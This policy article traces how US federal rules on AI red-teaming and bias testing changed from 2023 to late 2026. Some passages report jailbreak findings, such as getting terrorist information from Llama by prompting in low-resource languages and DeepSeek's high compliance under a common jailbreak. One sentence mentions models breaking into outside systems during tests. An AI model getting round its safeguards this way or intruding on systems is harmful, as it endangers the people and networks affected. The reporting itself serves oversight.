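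Checking an image generator for biased pictures makes sense, but OpenAI's own question about hiring applied more to GPT-4, because an employer is much more likely to sort job applications with a language model. The company may have relied on standard benchmarks to test GPT-4 for this, since it recommends human testers mainly where reliable benchmarks don't yet exist.

### NIST's answer to the order

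NIST had planned to combine the work of a public group on generative AI with responses to a request for comments. In July 2024 it published two documents relevant to the executive order's request for guidelines, one on bias and one on misuse, but it never produced a single manual for red teaming.

The first was AI 600-1, a guide to the risks of generative AI. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), a web page about its guidance, the agency developed it "in part to fulfill" the order. It came out on 26 July, exactly 270 days after Biden signed the order. FINOS's *NIST AI 600-1*, a reference page from a foundation for open-source software in finance, describes its twelve risk categories. They range from information about weapons to problems with suppliers' components, and one is "Harmful Bias and Homogenization". (Homogenization means that outputs become too alike.)

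The guide suggested red teaming for bias with counterfactual prompts, which change only one detail about a person, such as gender. A tester could use them to compare how a model treats otherwise identical résumés. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) notes that the guide also recommended having teams ready to respond when a system missed minimum thresholds for bias or accuracy. These recommendations were voluntary, and organisations could adapt them to their own priorities.

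The US AI Safety Institute, which NIST had set up after the order, wrote the second document, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2024). A footnote quotes the order's instruction on red-teaming guidelines. The document covers the deliberate use of a powerful model to cause harm, for example by developing weapons or attacking computer networks. It doesn't cover the résumé problem, in which an employer innocently relies on a biased model. The document was still a draft when Trump revoked the order.

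NIST's general advice therefore covered bias, but its specific advice for developers of the largest models was about misuse. Those developers were also the ones required to report.

### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

Commerce first collected information under the order through a mandatory survey, sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it believed were developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. It proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024) that September. Companies would have had to notify Commerce every quarter if they were training a model above the order's threshold or planned to do so within six months. Commerce would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days. It estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and data centres, and that "all or virtually all models in use" fell below the threshold for models.

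Commerce copied the order's definition of red teaming, including "harmful or discriminatory outputs". But when it explained which results it needed, it named only the four subjects on the order's temporary list, which left out bias. That list was to apply only until NIST issued guidance, and NIST had published AI 600-1, which has a category for bias, almost seven weeks before Commerce gave its explanation.

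The rule would still have allowed questions about bias. Commerce's questions had to cover the results of "relevant AI red-team testing", and the proposal let officials add other topics. Because the legal authority came from the Defense Production Act, Commerce argued that manufacturers of military equipment needed reliable models and that the government had to prepare for enemies using such models. That argument gave officials little reason to ask about problems such as bias in a hiring tool.

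Commerce would also have kept companies' answers confidential. Confidentiality is sensible for instructions on making a virus, but it would have hidden any results on discrimination from job applicants and from researchers who wanted to check them. Commerce had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order it depended on.

### The budget office's rules for agencies

The strongest requirements to test for bias applied to the government's own use of AI. In March 2024, OMB issued a memo, M-24-10, that gave agencies until 1 December to adopt minimum practices for AI affecting people's rights or safety. Agencies had to stop using any system that did not comply, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver. If a system affected rights, the agency had to assess whether it treated groups unfairly and reduce any discrimination it found. The agency also had to test the system under realistic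 conditions, which can reveal problems that a developer's laboratory tests miss.

In the same memo, OMB encouraged agencies buying generative AI to require test results from suppliers, including results of red teaming for discriminatory, misleading and unsafe outputs. This was closer to the order's broad definition of red teaming than anything Commerce proposed to ask for, but agencies did not have to follow the advice, and it covered only companies that had contracts with them. OMB issued a second memo that autumn, M-24-18, with more detailed rules for buying AI.

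### What the US AI Safety Institute tested

The US AI Safety Institute had no power to make companies submit their models, so it relied on agreements. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* said the work would build on both the order and the July 2023 commitments and would cover "a range of risk areas", a description broad enough to include bias.

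The tests the institute published were narrower. Working with its British counterpart, it reported on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and on OpenAI's o1 in December. The testers examined both models on biological knowledge, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. They also tried to bypass Claude's safeguards. They did not report on discrimination for either model.

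In his National Security Memorandum of 24 October 2024, Biden instructed the US AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two advanced models before their release. The tests were to assess whether the models could assist cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, or carry out malicious acts on their own. The institute could add other risks it identified.

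The memorandum also instructed the institute to advise developers on "societal risks", giving the misuse of models to harass or impersonate people as its example. The July 2023 commitments had used the same phrase 15 months earlier, but with bias and discrimination as the examples. The focus of the examples had shifted from harm a model might do to anyone in ordinary use to harm a malicious user might do with it. The memorandum's wording still allowed work on bias but no longer called for it.

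In November, the institute formed a taskforce with other agencies called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the taskforce's subjects as nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, conventional military capabilities "and more". The first members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, and they planned to run joint red teaming exercises. No agency that enforces civil rights law was on the initial list.

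There is a good case for this focus, because the government has secret knowledge about nuclear weapons that a company's testers lack, and only a few people can safely judge whether a model's advice would help someone build one. Many more people can test for bias, but outside researchers usually have to wait until a model is on sale. An institute with earlier access could also have caught discriminatory behaviour before employers started relying on the model.

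### The NIST exercise that was never published

That same autumn, NIST tried a broader kind of testing with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit whose team included Rumman Chowdhury, who had led the design of the DEF CON challenges. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) gives the organisers' account. The first stage was an online contest open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. Their tasks, none of which was specifically about discrimination, were to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser make factual errors, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers.

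The second stage took place in October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security in Arlington, Virginia. The organisers drew the testers from the contest's 30 highest scorers and split them into two teams. Each team attacked office software that used generative AI and looked for failures in six risk categories. The testers also had to judge whether AI 600-1, which NIST had released three months earlier, was useful for planning such attacks.

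WIRED revealed some of the results in August 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, about 40 testers found 139 new ways to get around the systems' safeguards. They tested Meta's language model Llama, the AI platform Anote, Synthesia's generator of video avatars, and a security product from Robust Intelligence. Testers could get information about joining terrorist groups from Llama by writing in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. They got other systems to reveal personal data or give guidance on cyberattacks.

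The figure of 139 shows that the safeguards failed in many ways, but not how serious each failure was or how often an ordinary user would encounter it. It also reveals little about bias. The public accounts mention disinformation, privacy and unhealthy emotional attachment to AI among the risks, but they give no example of discrimination and don't name all six categories. The teams could have tested for bias using NIST's broader list, but there is no public evidence that they did.

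The testers reportedly found that NIST had defined some risk categories too vaguely for them to apply, a finding that may have been more useful than the count. Kennedy and colleagues had designed the exercise partly in response to the same criticism, that popular lists of risks are too general to guide testing without knowledge of the setting. The DEF CON judges had run into a similar difficulty.

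In the same months, Humane Intelligence and Singapore's media and technology regulator ran a red-teaming exercise on multilingual and multicultural bias across nine countries and languages. The organisers adapted their method to local cultures and say the results helped build new benchmarks. Microsoft's red team recommends a similar role for human testers, finding out what needs measuring.

The team in the American exercise wrote a report on the weaknesses it found, but the report never came out, one participant confirms in the blog post *unofficial publication* (2025). The participant adds that "it was January 2025" without explaining further. According to The Decoder, people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One anonymous participant suspected that the reason was hostility to work on diversity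 and inclusion. Another explanation was that attention had shifted towards weapons of mass destruction.

NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the reason is uncertain. The change of president can't be the whole explanation if a former NIST employee was right that publishing such studies was already "very difficult" under Biden. Representatives of the companies attended the exercise and could learn about the flaws in their own products, but other organisations trying to use AI 600-1 could not find out which of its categories the testers had struggled with.

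## Federal AI testing since the order was revoked

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 along with dozens of Biden's other actions. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to review what agencies had done under the old order and undo anything that held back American leadership in AI.

### The dispute over social agendas

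Republicans complained that Biden's order burdened companies. In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order on state AI laws, Trump called Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry". Republicans also complained that it brought politics into the technology. The party's 2024 platform promised to repeal an order that "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". Senator Ted Cruz attacked NIST's safety standards as "woke" and as part of a plan to control speech. In Executive Order 14179, Trump wrote that AI systems should be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

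One serious concern is that officials who decide which outputs count as discriminatory or misleading gain some influence over what models say, and Biden's order gave them no standard for deciding. Critics could also cite Google's Gemini chatbot. In February 2024, Google stopped it from generating pictures of people after it had drawn America's founders and German soldiers of the 1940s as racially diverse. But no federal rule had required Google to make Gemini draw people this way, and a good bias test would have caught the problem. The DEF CON organisers had counted "overcorrection" as a failure six months earlier.

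Defenders of the order saw discrimination as one of the ways AI can hurt people. The order's opening section listed fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation alongside risks to national security. Civil rights law already banned much of this discrimination, whether or not a computer was involved. Ben Buchanan, who had been Biden's AI adviser, answered the complaint about burdens in a March 2025 interview with The New York Times by comparing safety rules to the signals and air brakes that allowed trains to run faster.

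The charge about social agendas fits Biden's rules for federal agencies, which required them to look for discrimination and reduce it, better than his requirements for developers. The four subjects on which developers had to report test results did not include bias.

### What survived

The revocation removed the basis for the reporting duty, and the Trump administration did not replace it. NIST's guide to generative AI was voluntary, so organisations could keep using it. The testing agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI had signed in 2024 did not depend on the order.

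The July 2023 commitments outlasted Executive Order 14110. According to their text, the companies intended them to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force, and no such federal regulations have come into force. Trump never formally withdrew the commitments, and it isn't clear what a withdrawal would have meant, since it was the companies that had made them.

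It is harder to establish whether the companies still consider themselves bound by the 2023 commitments. In March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had removed a page about the commitments from its website. Anthropic reaffirmed them only after this discovery, telling TechCrunch that it would add a section showing how its work matched them. The White House had created no procedure for renewing or leaving the commitments, so another signatory could drop them without telling anyone.

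### Security testing continues

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". The center would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and would still rely on voluntary agreements with companies. The new mission excluded little of the institute's existing work, because its published tests of Claude and o1 had not covered discrimination, but it made future work on societal harm much less likely.

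The White House's AI Action Plan, released that July, called on the institute to evaluate advanced models for national security risks, working with agencies that had expertise in weapons and cyberattacks. It also proposed a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for "transparency, effectiveness, use control, and security vulnerabilities". The proposal resembled the DEF CON exercise but left out the bias tasks.

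The security institute could evidently still test outputs for political slant when officials regarded the slant as a foreign threat. The plan asked it to study whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points, and in September 2025 the institute published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Much of the evaluation concerned security. When testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The institute also reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as the American models did.

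The institute later gained access to more American models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May 2026.

### A new meaning for bias

The Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its AI Risk Management Framework, the voluntary guidance that informed the DEF CON exercise. Companies could still test for bias, but they would have less official encouragement to do so.

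Hours after the plan came out, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a later order, it was meant to keep the government from using models with "ideological biases or social agendas". Under the order's two principles, language models that agencies buy must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be neutral. Neutrality means that developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in the outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

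Trump's order therefore still treated bias as a fault in a model, but it covered a different kind of bias. For example, an agency might buy a model to help sort job applications. If the developer had secretly instructed it to favour Black applicants, the model would clearly break the neutrality rule. If instead it ranked identical résumés lower under typically Black names because of patterns in its training data, nobody would have encoded the bias intentionally, and the rule would be much harder to apply. Both results would be discriminatory outputs under Biden's definition.

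In December 2025 the budget office, OMB, issued guidance on the order in memo M-26-04. Agencies must put the two principles into contracts for language models. They must also obtain basic documents, such as a summary of how the model works and a policy on acceptable use, and a way for users to report bad outputs. A supplier that breaks the terms can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model. In this respect the new policy is stricter than Biden's, which only encouraged agencies to ask suppliers for test results. But it relies heavily on what suppliers disclose, and problems such as a five-point gap in interview rates won't show up in a summary of a model's design.

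OMB had already replaced Biden's rules on how agencies use AI with memo M-25-21, issued in April 2025. The memo kept the requirements for testing before use, impact assessments and human oversight for "high-impact" systems, including those that affect civil rights. It dropped the separate requirement to assess whether a system treated groups unfairly and to reduce any discrimination found. An agency can still test for unfair treatment as part of its impact assessment.

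That same month, Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules, which concern unequal results. The laws remain, and people can still sue under some of them, but the order weakens the practical reason to measure results across groups.

Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws explains the reasoning most clearly. It warns that a Colorado ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results to avoid different outcomes for different groups. Accuracy and equal outcomes can conflict when the groups differ in some way that matters to the decision, but not when two résumés are identical except for the name, because a model can rate them the same without producing a false result.

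As its critics had feared, the administration redefined bias as ideological slant in its rules for buying language models and dropped the explicit requirement to check for discrimination from its rules for using AI.

### The June 2026 order and its secret framework

Trump moved back towards government testing in 2026, mainly because of cyberattacks. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to Scientific American's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, he had just backed away from an earlier draft order on AI safety, which was partly inspired by Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company considered too dangerous to release publicly.

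The order gave several departments 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Biden's order had instead used a public threshold based on the amount of computing used in training. That is a cruder measure of danger, but a company could calculate it itself.

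The departments also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", a select group that would also get early access. The government could therefore see a model well before the public did. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) describes the period as 30 days before public release, which differs from the order's text.

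Executive Order 14409 does not mention red teaming, bias or discrimination. It also omits biological and chemical weapons, so its testing provisions are narrower than the 2023 texts even on dangerous capabilities. It rules out any mandatory licence or approval for new models. According to JURIST, the White House contrasted the order's cooperative approach with Biden's "top-down" one, while Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat, objected that companies remained free to release powerful models. Scientific American describes Biden's approach as voluntary too, which is true of the July 2023 commitments but not of Executive Order 14110's requirement to report test results.

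A White House official told Axios that the departments had finished the framework on time (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, Axios reported that only participating companies would see the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News reported (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

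Groups that seldom agree objected to the secrecy. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that outsiders would not learn what the evaluation criteria were, which companies the framework covered or who the trusted partners were. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked Trump to publish the framework. They accepted that some parts might have to stay confidential, but argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller ones. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, also signed, though the letter included no request for discrimination tests.

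Developers could train models to pass the test questions if they were public, and attackers might learn from them. These are good reasons to keep the questions secret, but not to withhold a list of the risks covered. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records and in September received 132 pages, which the AI researcher Gary Marcus describes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) as almost entirely redacted. The administration later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework might cover more than cyberattacks, but the order didn't require it to.

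### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a new set of voluntary promises at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had signed the July 2023 commitments, and Nvidia had joined in September 2023. The sixth company, Elon Musk's xAI, had never signed them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a response to a series of AI safety failures, several of which involved models getting into outside computer systems during tests.

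Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that under the accord, each company must monitor its models during training and deployment for risks in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and make sure the models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team and then an independent outside evaluator check that these controls work, and a committee of the board receives the reports. Neither this article nor Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) mentions any societal harm or a definition of red teaming.

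The accord is more demanding in some ways than the July 2023 commitments, which included outside testing of models before release but no outside check on the companies' own safety controls and no role for their boards. But the 2023 signatories promised to publish their findings, whereas reports under the new accord go to the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time, much as Biden's White House had called its commitments a first step. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only "a start", according to Basu.

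| Measure | Defines red teaming? | Risks it names for testing | Societal harm included? | Binds companies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 commitments | No | Weapons, cyber, tool use, self-replication, bias | Yes | No |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Yes | Biological weapons, cyber, influence on events, self-replication | In the definition, but not the first reporting list | Yes, to report results |
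| Executive Order 14319 (2025) | No | Untruthful or ideologically slanted outputs | Yes, mainly as ideological bias | Only federal suppliers |
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | No | Advanced cyber capabilities | No | No |
| Testing framework (August 2026) | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unknown | No |
| Accord (September 2026) | None reported | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, unintended hacking | None reported | No |

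That day, Trump also signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), a separate order that makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

### The institute loses its public voice

By October the testing institute had a matching name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported plans to transfer three of the institute's senior officials to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited about six months earlier to help run the institute. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the institute had been asked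 to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the institute's independence.

The administration had already told the institute to pause public reports on the models it reviewed while officials carried out the June order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. By November the institute had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Outsiders could see what the institute had tested from its 2024 reports, but they now have no comparable way to check its work.
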